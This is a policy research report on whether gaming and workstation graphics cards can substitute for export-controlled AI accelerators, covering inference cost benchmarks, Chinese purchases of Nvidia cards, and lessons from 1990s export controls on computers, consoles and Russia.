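The most direct comparison of gaming cards on larger models is *RTX 4090 vs RTX 5090 vs RTX PRO 6000* (Trifonov, 2025), by Dmitry Trifonov of CloudRift, which rents out graphics cards. Trifonov ran three models at 4 bits, with 200 or 400 simultaneous requests, each with 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. The table gives the cost per million tokens, input and output together, at hourly prices of $0.39, $0.65 and $1.29 per card.

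| Model | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | $0.048 (1 card) | $0.040 (1 card) | $0.043 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $0.46 (2 cards) | $0.29 (2 cards) | $0.35 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | $0.25 (4 cards) | $0.16 (4 cards) | $0.11 |

The costs for Llama are calculated from Trifonov's measured speeds and prices. The RTX 5090 is cheapest for the first two models, and the workstation card is cheapest for the model that would otherwise need four cards, as one would expect from cards with slow links.

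One H100 can also hold GLM-4.5-Air. In a later test, *RTX PRO 6000 vs Datacenter GPUs* (Trifonov, 2025) measured 2,987 tokens a second on an H100, at $0.25 per million tokens. Four RTX 5090s had reached 4,622 tokens a second in the earlier test, for about the same hourly price. The prices came from different rental firms, and at the hourly rent of $0.89 per card in *BOute*, the RTX 5090s would cost $0.21 per million tokens. Four gaming cards are thus a reasonable substitute for one H100 on this model, at least while rents stay near these levels.

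The later test also covered servers with eight cards. The RTX PRO 6000 has the same chip as the RTX 5090 and also lacks NVLink, so its results show how slow links between cards affect performance once memory is no longer the main problem.

| Model | Cards per copy | RTX PRO 6000 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, 4-bit | 1 | $0.30 | $0.31 | $0.26 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, 4-bit | 4 | $1.03 | $1.01 | $0.78 |
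| GLM-4.6, 8-bit | 8 | $1.72 | $0.76 | $0.72 |

When each copy of the model runs on one card, the workstation card costs about the same to use as the H100. When each copy is split across eight cards, the workstation card costs more than twice as much, because the cards spend so much time exchanging results. The RTX 5090 has a third of the workstation card's memory, so it would reach that point with smaller models.

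Better software could recover some of this. *PipeMax* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran models on eight RTX 5090s with pipeline parallelism, which needs little communication between cards. Each card works on one group of conversations at a time, so PipeMax moves the other groups' stored context to the computer's main memory and fetches it back just before the card needs it, which leaves room for larger batches. PipeMax processed up to 2.51 times as many tokens as vLLM, a widely used inference program. A gain that large would bring the workstation card's $1.72 down to about $0.69, slightly less than the H100's cost. But 2.51 was the best case and was measured on different cards, and the method is meant for work where nobody is waiting for the answer.

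Cards without NVLink compare much worse when users are waiting for the output. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* compares the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, with the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators linked by NVLink. Both ran a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters at 4-bit precision, on requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At 56 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.017 on the rack and $0.194 on the workstation cards, about 11 times as much. The rack served about 3,000 users at once at this speed, and the workstation cards about 10. The price ratio may be too high, because for some systems SemiAnalysis counts only the chips that process prompts or only those that generate answers, but even half that ratio would far outweigh the card's lower price.

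Electricity affects cost less than rent does. At their maximum draw, four RTX 5090s would use about 0.14 kilowatt-hours per million tokens on GLM-4.5-Air, and an H100 about 0.065. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the RTX 5090s would add 0.6 cents in electricity but save 4 to 9 cents in rent. Power use becomes decisive if the supply of electricity is fixed, because H100s would produce about twice as many tokens per megawatt. A workstation card also uses less power than the RTX 5090s. In *NVIDIA’s 96GB RTX PRO 6000 Matches Four RTX 5090s*, Mujtaba reports a hobbyist's test in which one such card ran a 230-billion-parameter model as fast as four RTX 5090s with a quarter of the power.

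### Long contexts

Coding agents, which write software over many steps, produce very long conversations. In the agent records that Jiang, Glušac and colleagues analysed, a typical step added 875 tokens to about 119,000 already stored. With Llama 3.3 70B at 16 bits, the stored context would grow to 22.6 gigabytes in the median session and to at least 74 gigabytes in one session in ten. The median session's context would fill most of an RTX 5090's memory, even without the model itself.

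Long contexts also reduce the H100's lead over the RTX PRO 6000. Trifonova (2026), in *Blackwell Dominates*, repeated CloudRift's eight-card test of GLM-4.6 with longer requests, using 8,000 tokens in and 8,000 out. The H100 server slowed by 64% and the RTX PRO 6000 server by 39%, so the H100 server went from 2.9 times as fast to 1.7 times as fast. The H100's smaller memory is a likely reason.

Whether the RTX PRO 6000 or the H100 is cheaper depends on the assumed hardware costs. Trifonova estimated that owning and running the hardware costs $1.25 per million tokens for the RTX PRO 6000 and $1.50 for the H100. At the ownership costs in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, both would cost $0.92. At the rental prices in CloudRift's earlier test, the H100 would be cheaper, at $2.11 against $2.81 for the RTX PRO 6000. The B200, a newer accelerator, was the cheapest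 in Trifonova's test at $0.74. These comparisons have little bearing on the RTX 5090, because eight of them hold 256 gigabytes, too little for GLM-4.6 at 8 bits.

### Keeping most of the model in ordinary memory

Ordinary computer memory is slower than the high-bandwidth memory in accelerators, but it costs about $3 per gigabyte instead of $30, according to Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*. They ran the full DeepSeek-R1 at 8-bit precision on a server with two RTX 5090s, two ordinary server processors and 1.15 terabytes of main memory.

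The experts stay in main memory and run on the processors, while the graphics card handles the parts of the model that every token uses. For each token, the processors read about 20 gigabytes at up to 1,228 GB/s and the card reads about 17 gigabytes. These reads take at least 26 milliseconds in total, which would allow at most 39 tokens a second. The system reached 21.5 tokens a second for one user. With a 4-bit version of the model it reached 28, while KTransformers, an earlier program that works similarly, reached 22 on the same machine.

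The processors are too slow at arithmetic to handle prompts, so the system instead streams the experts through the graphics cards while the cards process the prompt. Moving the model takes as long for a short prompt as for a long one, so this method helps only above about 4,000 tokens. With both cards, the system could process 45,000 prompt tokens in 30 seconds.

Serving more people does little to improve the economics. With six users, the server generated only 1.6 times as many tokens as with one, or about 35 a second in total. Even if it ran at that rate for two years, the two graphics cards alone would cost about $1.80 per million output tokens. The design lets a small office or laboratory run a very large model privately, but it is unsuitable for a public service.

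### Generating data for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses inference as part of training. The model generates many answers to a set of problems, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Generating the answers can take up much of the computing time, but many separate copies of the model can share the work. The copies don't have to exchange data and only need the new parameters after an update. For an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter, that is 16 gigabytes, which takes about 13 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second network.

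Bandwidth per dollar matters most for this work. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) compared the H800 with the H20, which has slow arithmetic but fast memory. The H20 was 2.72 times as cost-efficient at generating answers, while the H800 was 3.12 times as cost-efficient at training. According to figures from Jiang, Glušac and colleagues, an RTX 5090 has about seven times as much bandwidth per dollar of purchase price as an H100, so it should be very good value for models that fit in its memory.

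Researchers have already run the whole training procedure for small models on gaming cards. *PocketRL* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on one RTX 5090, which rented for about $0.65 an hour on average. *CTRL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s and used main memory to store the numbers needed for training.

A developer of a leading model would have to split each copy across dozens of gaming cards. Slow links between the cards matter less here than in a chat service, because no user is waiting and a pipeline like PipeMax's can keep the cards busy with large batches. Nobody seems to have published a test at that scale, but this is probably the job in building a large model where gaming cards could best take over work from scarce accelerators.

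## What Chinese buyers use graphics cards for, and at what scale

Chinese technology companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in one year to make up for a shortage of AI computing power. By October 2026 they had also ordered over six million RTX PRO 5500s, a new workstation card, mainly for inference. Nvidia will probably deliver only a small part of those orders by the end of 2027. There is much less evidence on how many gaming cards Chinese AI companies use.

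### The million cards

The figure of a million comes from an October 2026 Financial Times report that cited industry insiders. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, Chinese production of AI chips doubled in 2026 but could not keep up with demand from the country's biggest technology companies, which filled the gap with cards that comply with the US controls.

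The total combines gaming and workstation cards. If most of the million were workstation cards, a stricter limit on gaming cards alone would do little to reduce Chinese computing power.

The million cards are very unlikely to include the RTX PRO 5500, because Nvidia planned to send out the first samples only in December. The companies must have bought older cards. They may have bought the RTX 4090 D, which Chinese cloud services reportedly run with 48 gigabytes of memory, or the RTX PRO 5000, a workstation card that NVIDIA (2026) lists with 2,064 AI TOPS and 48 or 72 gigabytes of memory. The RTX PRO 5000 has a TPP of 4,128, by the same calculation as for the RTX 5090, which is below the ceiling of 4,800.

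### The RTX PRO 5500

Nvidia announced the RTX PRO 5500 in September 2026. The table compares it with the RTX 5090, using specifications from ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026) and TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*.

| | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 5500 |
|---|---|---|
| Active processing blocks | 170 | 170 |
| TPP | 6,704 | presumably just under 4,800 |
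| Memory | 32 GB | 84 GB, error-correcting |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 1,398 GB/s |
| Connection | PCIe 5.0 | PCIe 5.0 |
| Maximum power | 575 W | 600 W |
| Price | $1,999 at launch | $17,999 from a US reseller |

Nvidia can sell the RTX PRO 5500 in China without a licence only if its TPP is below 4,800. At the RTX 5090's clock speed, the card's 170 processing blocks would normally give a TPP of about 6,700. Nvidia has therefore presumably slowed the card's matrix operations, as it did with the RTX 5090 D, which reaches 4,750. The RTX PRO 5500 has as many circuits as the RTX 5090 but is probably slower in AI work, although TechRadar writes that the two cards share almost everything that matters for computing.

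The export restrictions of April 2025 also seem to limit memory bandwidth. *Nvidias new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms*, a Reuters story published by The Standard in September 2025, put the limit at 1.4 terabytes (1,400 gigabytes) per second. The RTX PRO 5500 is just below that. According to ServerNews, the card has 416 data lines, which would carry 1,456 GB/s at the RTX 5090's speed per line, so Nvidia evidently slowed the memory as well. Such a limit would also explain the reduced bandwidth of the RTX 5090 D V2, although Nvidia's own account of the April restrictions gives no figure.

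The exemption also requires that Nvidia does not design or market the card for data centres. Nvidia calls it a "Workstation Edition", but ServerNews and TechRadar describe it as a card for rack-mounted workstations. According to TechRadar, it comes with blower or liquid cooling. A buyer can therefore probably put it in a server without the conversion that workshops do on gaming cards.

The RTX PRO 5500's large memory makes it much better than a gaming card at serving many users. With a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter, it has room for 19 conversations of 7,600 tokens each, about as many as an H100. It can generate at most about 320 tokens a second in total, compared with about 750 for an H100 and 105 for an RTX 4090 with 48 gigabytes of memory.

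The card may also be better for training than its TPP suggests. If Nvidia left out the half-speed limit it places on gaming cards, as it did with the RTX PRO 6000, the RTX PRO 5500 can reach almost 300 teraflops at 16 bits, about twice as many as an RTX 5090 D or an H20. Its PCIe connection would still limit it in large training runs.

### Orders and deliveries

On October 20, Reuters reported that Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance had together ordered over three million RTX PRO 5500s at about $11,400 each. Three sources said the companies would use the cards mainly for inference, as Stan noted. Two weeks later, Bloomberg published delivery estimates, which Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) summarised.

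| | RTX PRO 5500 cards |
|---|---|
| Ordered by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | over 3 million |
| Ordered by all Chinese customers | over 6 million |
| Most that Nvidia could make worldwide in 2027 | 3 million |
| 5–10% of all Chinese orders, the share Nvidia said it might fill | 300,000–600,000 |
| Deliveries to China by the end of 2027, as one large buyer projects | 700,000 |
| Deliveries to China by about early March 2027 | about 60,000 |

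The estimates come from different unnamed sources but are roughly consistent, since 700,000 cards would be about 12% of the orders. The first batches, due by December, contain only thousands of cards. Two of Reuters' sources expected Nvidia to reserve much of its capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, for Rubin, its next data-centre platform.

The orders probably overstate what the companies want. A buyer that expects to receive a tenth of its order has reason to ask for more than it needs, and it is unclear how freely the buyers can cancel. There is firmer evidence for a smaller purchase. The Korean journalist 권 (2026) reported in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* that Tansun Technology, a company listed in Shenzhen, had told the stock exchange it would buy 20,000 of the cards. They would cost about $228 million at the price Reuters gave. Tansun warned that shortages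 and foreign restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery.

China's government could also stop the cards at the border, as it reportedly did with the RTX 5090 D V2 in May. Nvidia did not confirm Bloomberg's delivery figures. A company spokesperson criticised both the American controls and China's import limits.

### Why a similar card sold poorly in 2025

In 2025 Nvidia offered Chinese companies the RTX 6000D, a card with similar performance and the same memory bandwidth. JPMorgan expected Nvidia to make about 1.5 million cards in the second half of that year, and Morgan Stanley predicted 2 million. But The Standard reported in September that some major technology companies had decided not to order any because they considered the card expensive for what it did.

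The prices in that report show why. The table converts them to dollars and adds the RTX PRO 5500 for comparison. Bandwidth per dollar is a reasonable measure of value here, because the RTX 6000D was mainly for inference.

| Card | Price | Bandwidth | GB/s per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 6000D (2025) | about $7,000 | 1,398 GB/s | 200 |
| RTX 5090 on the grey market (2025) | under $3,500 | 1,792 GB/s | over 510 |
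| H20 (2025) | $10,000–12,000 | 4,000 GB/s | 330–400 |
| RTX PRO 5500 (2026) | about $11,400 | 1,398 GB/s | 120 |

The RTX 5090 also beat the RTX 6000D in the companies' tests. It was under US restrictions, but grey-market sellers in China had plenty. The companies were also waiting for their H20 orders to go through and hoped Washington would approve the B30A. Reuters expected that accelerator to perform up to six times as well as the H20 at twice the price.

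China's internet regulator also told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX 6000D, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025) reported that Chinese officials had come to believe domestic AI chips were at least as good as the reduced versions Nvidia could sell in China. Before the regulator stepped in, several companies had indicated that they would order tens of thousands of cards, far fewer than the analysts had forecast, so government pressure doesn't fully explain the weak sales.

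A year later, Chinese companies ordered millions of a similar card at a price more than 60% higher. Two of Reuters' sources attributed the change to a continuing shortage of computing power and fading hopes that Washington would allow better chips. Nvidia has since discontinued the RTX 6000D, and its price in China has reportedly doubled. Chinese companies seem to treat such cards as a second choice, so demand depends heavily on what else is available, and tighter controls on accelerators would increase it.

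### Computing power rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia accelerators they cannot import by renting them in data centres outside China. This became harder in November 2026. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a quota of 51% for non-Chinese customers. BIS's new licence requirement for supplying such data centres then took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported that Nvidia had warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits under the rule.

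Chinese AI companies rushed to secure Nvidia capacity in the days before the rule came out, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). They placed their orders for the RTX PRO 5500 before the rule came out, so it cannot have caused those orders, though the companies may have expected tighter limits.

Graphics cards are a poor replacement for rented accelerators in training large models because the links between them are slow. But a company that loses some of its rented accelerators can move inference to cards in China and keep the remaining accelerators for training. The new limits therefore probably increase demand for cards even among companies that wouldn't train on them. In the short run, the extra demand is likely to raise prices more than the number of cards in use, since Nvidia already has more orders than it can fill.

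### Idle cards and smuggled accelerators

Some Chinese data centres seem to have had more cards than they could use. Tech-Critter relayed a DigiTimes report that data centres with large stocks of 48-gigabyte RTX 4090 Ds were refurbishing them and selling them as new. They needed to run at more than 70% of capacity to make a profit, but were running below 20%. Renting out the cards would have taken years to recover their cost, so selling them brought in money faster.

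This was in 2025. Reuters' sources described a shortage in late 2026, which suggests that the market has changed since. Idle capacity and a shortage can also exist at the same time. A small operator with a few thousand modified gaming cards may have no customers while ByteDance needs many more chips, because ByteDance wants large clusters of reliable, identical hardware. The sales also show that buyers were willing to pay good prices for the cards, although not necessarily for AI work.

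Chinese companies also pay high prices for smuggled accelerators. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* cites a Financial Times finding that sellers in China had sold $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips, including the B200, a leading accelerator. By November 2026, a rack of B300s cost $2.8 million on the black market, Downing reported. The same money would buy about 245 RTX PRO 5500s at the price in the Chinese orders. Companies would be unlikely to pay so much, and risk losing the goods, if lawful cards could do the same work. The cards could still be useful, because a company could use smuggled accelerators for training and cards for inference.

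### Universities and the defence industry

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records for purchases of restricted Nvidia chips. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They got the chips as part of larger contracts, through companies without credentials. Most buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

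The chips cost about $30,000 each on average, close to the price of an H100 and many times that of an RTX 5090, so most were probably accelerators. C4ADS counted only restricted chips that the records named explicitly, which leaves out every card that was legal to export. Its total is therefore weak evidence for or against the use of gaming cards by military researchers.

The evidence of civilian research is clearer. The Tsinghua University team that trained Puro-2B used 24 RTX 5090s and later 96, tiny numbers compared with those of the technology companies. At launch prices, 96 cards cost about $192,000, which a research group can afford much more easily than a large cluster of accelerators.

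### How many H100s a million cards would equal

Without a breakdown by model, the H100 equivalent of the million cards can only be given as a range. The table shows how many H100s would match a million cards of a single model on each measure. It assumes that the gaming cards have Nvidia's half-speed limit, that the workstation cards do not, and that the RTX PRO 5500 has a TPP of 4,800.

| A million of | 16-bit arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Memory size |
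|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 D with 48 GB | 150,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 150,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| RTX PRO 5000 with 48 GB | 260,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 300,000 | 420,000 | 1,050,000 |

The million cards equal roughly 150,000 to 260,000 H100s in arithmetic and 300,000 to 400,000 in memory bandwidth. These ranges exclude the RTX PRO 5500, which came too late to be counted. The figures would be lower if many of the cards were weaker models. A million RTX 5080s, for example, would match only about 115,000 H100s in arithmetic.

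By the same method, orders and expected deliveries give very different totals. The six million RTX PRO 5500s ordered would have the memory bandwidth of 2.5 million H100s. The 700,000 that one buyer expects Nvidia to deliver by the end of 2027 would match about 290,000 H100s, and the 60,000 expected by early March would match about 25,000.

These totals ignore the links between the cards. Added up, 60,000 RTX PRO 5500s equal about 18,000 H100s, more than the 12,000 or so that could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. But the cards would spend so much time waiting for data from one another that the run would probably take much longer. The conversion is more realistic for inference, at least with models that fit on one card or a few. DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up about 800 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it needs at least ten RTX PRO 5500s, ten H100s or 25 RTX 5090s.

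Numerical precision changes the result too. The RTX PRO 5500 presumably supports 4-bit arithmetic, like other cards with its chip, while the H100 needs at least 8 bits. If each chip uses the lowest precision it supports, a million of the cards do as many operations as 600,000 H100s. They equal about 80,000 B300s, which also support 4-bit arithmetic, by operations, or 175,000 by bandwidth. American companies now install chips of the B300's generation, so comparisons with the H100 overstate the Chinese purchases relative to current American hardware.

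The conversion also assumes that owners keep their cards busy and have the electricity to run them. A million RTX PRO 5500s would draw up to 600 megawatts, about twice as much as the 420,000 H100s with the same total bandwidth. If the cards ran at 20% of capacity, as some data centres reportedly did in 2025, a million of them would do only as much work as 200,000 at full capacity.

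## Earlier controls on mass-market computing hardware

Export controls worked much better on computers that were few, large and expensive than on widely sold ones, which governments have rarely kept out of a particular country for long. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers, but had to raise its limit almost a thousandfold in eight years as ordinary machines exceeded it. Japan tightened export rules for a games console in 2000 and relaxed them within weeks. Since 2022 Russia has faced something close to an embargo on computer hardware, but chips have kept arriving through other countries.

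### Performance limits in the 1990s

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, describes how the personal computer ended this policy. Factories around the world were making millions of small machines, and no agency could track them. In January 1985 the Commerce Department freed some personal computers from control for the first time, including the IBM PC-XT.

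Supercomputers were easier to control. The United States and Japan, the two main producers, agreed in 1984 to restrict them jointly, and until 1991 they used a list of about ten named models. They then replaced the list with a limit of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Like TPP today, MTOPS was a calculated peak that took account of the length of the numbers being processed.

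The table shows the main changes to the limit for China and Russia, mostly as given in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

| Year | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | 6,500 |
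| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

From 1993 to 2002 the limit doubled about every ten months on average. The Bureau of Industry and Security, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, explained in 1999 that tens of thousands of computers rated at 2,000 MTOPS would soon be available, and that single chips would exceed that level within months. By 2004 most new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. If the government had kept the 1994 limit, it would have needed to license ordinary office computers four to eight times over it.

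Still, the government sometimes raised the limit before the market required it. It justified the 2002 increase by telling Congress that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, asked the companies and reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Commerce Department officials had done no formal study of foreign supply because, they said, the industry had made its case informally.

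Higher limits also reduced oversight. GAO told a Senate hearing in 1998 that licence applications for fast computers had fallen from 459 in 1995 to 125 in 1997 (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). China bought 77 such computers without individual licences between January 1996 and September 1997. One Sun computer reached a Chinese military research institute through a Hong Kong distributor, but it was returned to the United States later in 1997. It seems unlikely that the government could recover a graphics card in this way.

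Officials could not keep up even with checks on licensed exports. A 1997 law required them to verify where every computer above 2,000 MTOPS went in China, Russia and similar countries. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for machines that were no longer fast enough to be controlled.

### The lower limit of controllability

Goodman and colleagues argued that a performance limit makes sense only if some important military work requires fast computers, some hostile country is able to do that work, and the computers can be kept from that country. The last condition sets a lower bound on any useful limit, because machines below a certain performance are too numerous, too small and too easily resold to track.

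The study treated controllability as a matter of degree. Even an imperfect control is useful if it makes buyers pay more, wait longer, go without the manufacturer's support or risk discovery. These difficulties shrink as the controlled machine's performance gets closer to that of ordinary machines, until the control does little except burden exporters.

For mid-1995, the study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, based on workstations with several processors. Customers could buy a modest version for a few hundred thousand dollars and add processors themselves without the manufacturer knowing. The study assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after launch, when many were in use and a second-hand market had developed.

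Military needs set the upper bound. One group of weapons research and design tasks required at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, such as detailed weather forecasting, required at least about 10,000. A limit of 6,000 would therefore have been enforceable and useful in 1995. But the study expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000, by which point computers that export controls could not restrict would be able to perform both groups of tasks.

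GAO objected that the study had not shown that the machines were uncontrollable, because it had no systematic evidence on their worldwide availability or the cost of controlling them. Manufacturers' estimates of how many installed machines they could keep track of ranged from about 200 to several thousand. GAO also found that American companies' subsidiaries dominated the overseas market, so China and Russia could not easily buy equivalents from anyone outside US control. These objections are serious for the study's exact numbers but less so for its general argument, since the desktop computers of 2004 exceeded the limits of the 1990s.

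In a follow-up study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded that the controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". They had trouble finding uses that were extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country and impossible without hardware that could be controlled.

### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole control system ineffective because a buyer who couldn't get one fast computer could link many slower ones. The limit was then 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), but people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence. One cluster pictured in the report was at a research centre in India, and exporting a single computer of that speed to India required a licence.

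Goodman and colleagues had agreed that clusters were uncontrollable, but advised against basing the limit on them. The links between clustered workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside an integrated machine. Clusters did well when each computer could work alone, as in image analysis, and poorly when the computers had to keep exchanging results, as in weather prediction. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were also harder to operate than to build.

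Consumer cards show the same pattern today, with inference on small models corresponding to image analysis and training large models to weather prediction. The disadvantage in connection speed is much smaller than it was in 1995, as an RTX 5090's PCIe connection is about a seventh as fast as an H100's NVLink.

### A Macintosh and two PlayStations

Apple launched the Power Mac G4 desktop computer in August 1999 and advertised it as the first personal computer the US government had classified as a weapon. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* still describes this as an export ban. Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) confirms that Apple could not freely sell the computer in China, Vietnam, Pakistan and many other countries.

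The actual rule was milder, since a civilian sale of the slowest G4 to China needed a licence only if an agency objected. That model could do up to 3.2 billion operations a second, or very roughly 3,200 MTOPS. This was above the 2,000 MTOPS at which an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department ten days before shipping to China, but well below the 7,000 MTOPS at which every civilian sale needed a licence. The notice period was still a nuisance for a product sold in shops. The government had announced a higher notification level in July, before the launch, but by law the change could not take effect for six months. Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* notes that the restriction gave Apple a "headline grabbing marketing gimmick" in the meantime.

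Japan also restricted exports of the PlayStation 2. Anyone exporting more than $472 worth of goods with potential military uses needed a licence, and the console cost $376, so the rule applied to anyone taking two of them abroad. Sony confirmed the restriction to the Los Angeles Times, in *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*, but would not comment on the military uses. The famous claim about missile guidance came from a newspaper that compared the console's fast image processing with that of a guidance system. Sony expected to get its permit. *Loosened Controls* (Hong, 2000) reported on April 18, 2000, that the trade ministry was simplifying the procedure after reclassifying the console as a general-purpose product. The ministry had decided that a procedure for military goods did not suit a mass-market toy, but it had not shown that the chip was harmless.

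Ten years later the US Air Force showed that games consoles could do military computing. Its Condor cluster is often described as a supercomputer made of 1,760 PlayStation 3s, the number given in the official announcement, *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer* (Littell, 2010). Luley, Usmail and Barnell, who worked at the laboratory that built it, counted 1,716 in *Energy Efficiency Evaluation and Benchmarking of AFRL's Condor High Performance Computer* (2011). The consoles supplied 270 of the cluster's 500 teraflops of peak speed. Most of the rest came from 156 Nvidia Tesla cards, which were early data-centre accelerators.

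Condor cost about $2 million, while the cheapest comparable supercomputers cost $50 million to $80 million, according to *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input* (Graham, 2010). The laboratory's director of high-performance computing told Graham that Condor was about the 35th-fastest computer in the world. That ranking is doubtful, because the official list uses a benchmark that the laboratory could not run on the whole machine at once. Each console had only 256 megabytes of memory, but Condor was well suited to tasks that its engineers could divide into small pieces, such as processing radar images, and they had chosen the hardware for those tasks. In April 2010, eight months before Condor's official opening, Sony made further projects of this kind harder, without any government order, by releasing a software update that removed the option to install Linux on the console.

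### Russia and Belarus since 2022

The closest thing to an embargo on consumer hardware began on February 24, 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States started requiring a licence to export to Russia anything in the electronics, computer and telecommunications chapters of its control list, and adopted a general policy of refusing applications. Those chapters include many ordinary computers and components that had previously gone to Russia without a licence. The United States extended the controls to Belarus a week later.

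An exception still let exporters send personal computers, phones and some other devices to private individuals, but not to the government. It covered graphics cards only if they were not on the control list. BIS narrowed the exception in 2024.

Manufacturers went further than the rules required. Intel and AMD suspended deliveries in early March 2022, and Nvidia stopped shipments and closed its Russian business that October. TSMC stopped making chips for Russian designers, which left no comparable factory to make Russia's Baikal and Elbrus processors.

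Russia responded by legalising parallel imports, the sale of genuine branded goods without the brand owner's consent. A shop could now openly stock cards that a trader had bought in Kazakhstan or China. Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper, examined Russian customs records and reported in April 2023 that most of the large shipments of American-branded chips came from Hong Kong or mainland China.

Those records covered many kinds of chips, and trade statistics grouped graphics cards with other computer parts, so neither shows how many gaming cards arrived. Shop prices are also hard to interpret, because the rouble collapsed and recovered within a few months in 2022 and a slump in cryptocurrency mining made graphics cards cheaper worldwide. The Russian case is fairly good evidence that restricted chips reached Russia, but it provides little evidence of how much the indirect route added to the price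 of a gaming card.

The contrast between finished goods and manufacturing is clearer. Traders could replace Nvidia's Russian distributors within months, but nobody could replace TSMC.

### How today's cards compare

The table applies the factors that Goodman and colleagues used in 1995 to the RTX 5090.

| Factor | What made a computer hard to control in 1995 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | needs no special room or cooling | fits in a suitcase |
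| Price | under about $500,000 | $1,999 at launch |
| Number in use | more than 200 to several thousand | mass-market product |
| Sales | through dealers and resellers | through card makers, distributors and shops |
| Upgrades | buyer can add processors | buyer can add cards |
| Resale | second-hand market after about two years | individuals can resell it at any time |

The RTX 5090 meets every condition for being uncontrollable, most of them by a wide margin. Grey-market prices also suggest that it is hard to control. Chinese buyers could get one for under $3,500 in 2025, at most 75% above its launch price, which is a small premium for a company short of computing power.

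Supply has become more concentrated, however. In 1995 Intel, Digital Equipment, Sun, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and others all made processors suitable for fast computers. Nvidia and AMD now design nearly all the chips in powerful gaming cards, and TSMC makes most of them. The United States has also coordinated its chip controls with allies that Mastanduno (2025) calls "key players in the semiconductor sector". A government can therefore change what a card can do by dealing with two companies, before the cards reach thousands of shops. In 1998 GAO similarly proposed physically modifying computers for China and Russia so that buyers could not upgrade them past the limit. Nvidia's China-specific variants apply the same idea to gaming cards, but full-strength versions remain on sale in much of the world.

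The limit may also become outdated more slowly than those of the 1990s. The RTX 5090's TPP is only 27% higher than that of the RTX 4090, which came out more than two years earlier. By contrast, the limit on computers rose about sevenfold in the sixteen months to January 2002. However, one generation of cards is weak evidence of a trend, and the increase from the previous generation to the RTX 4090 was far larger.

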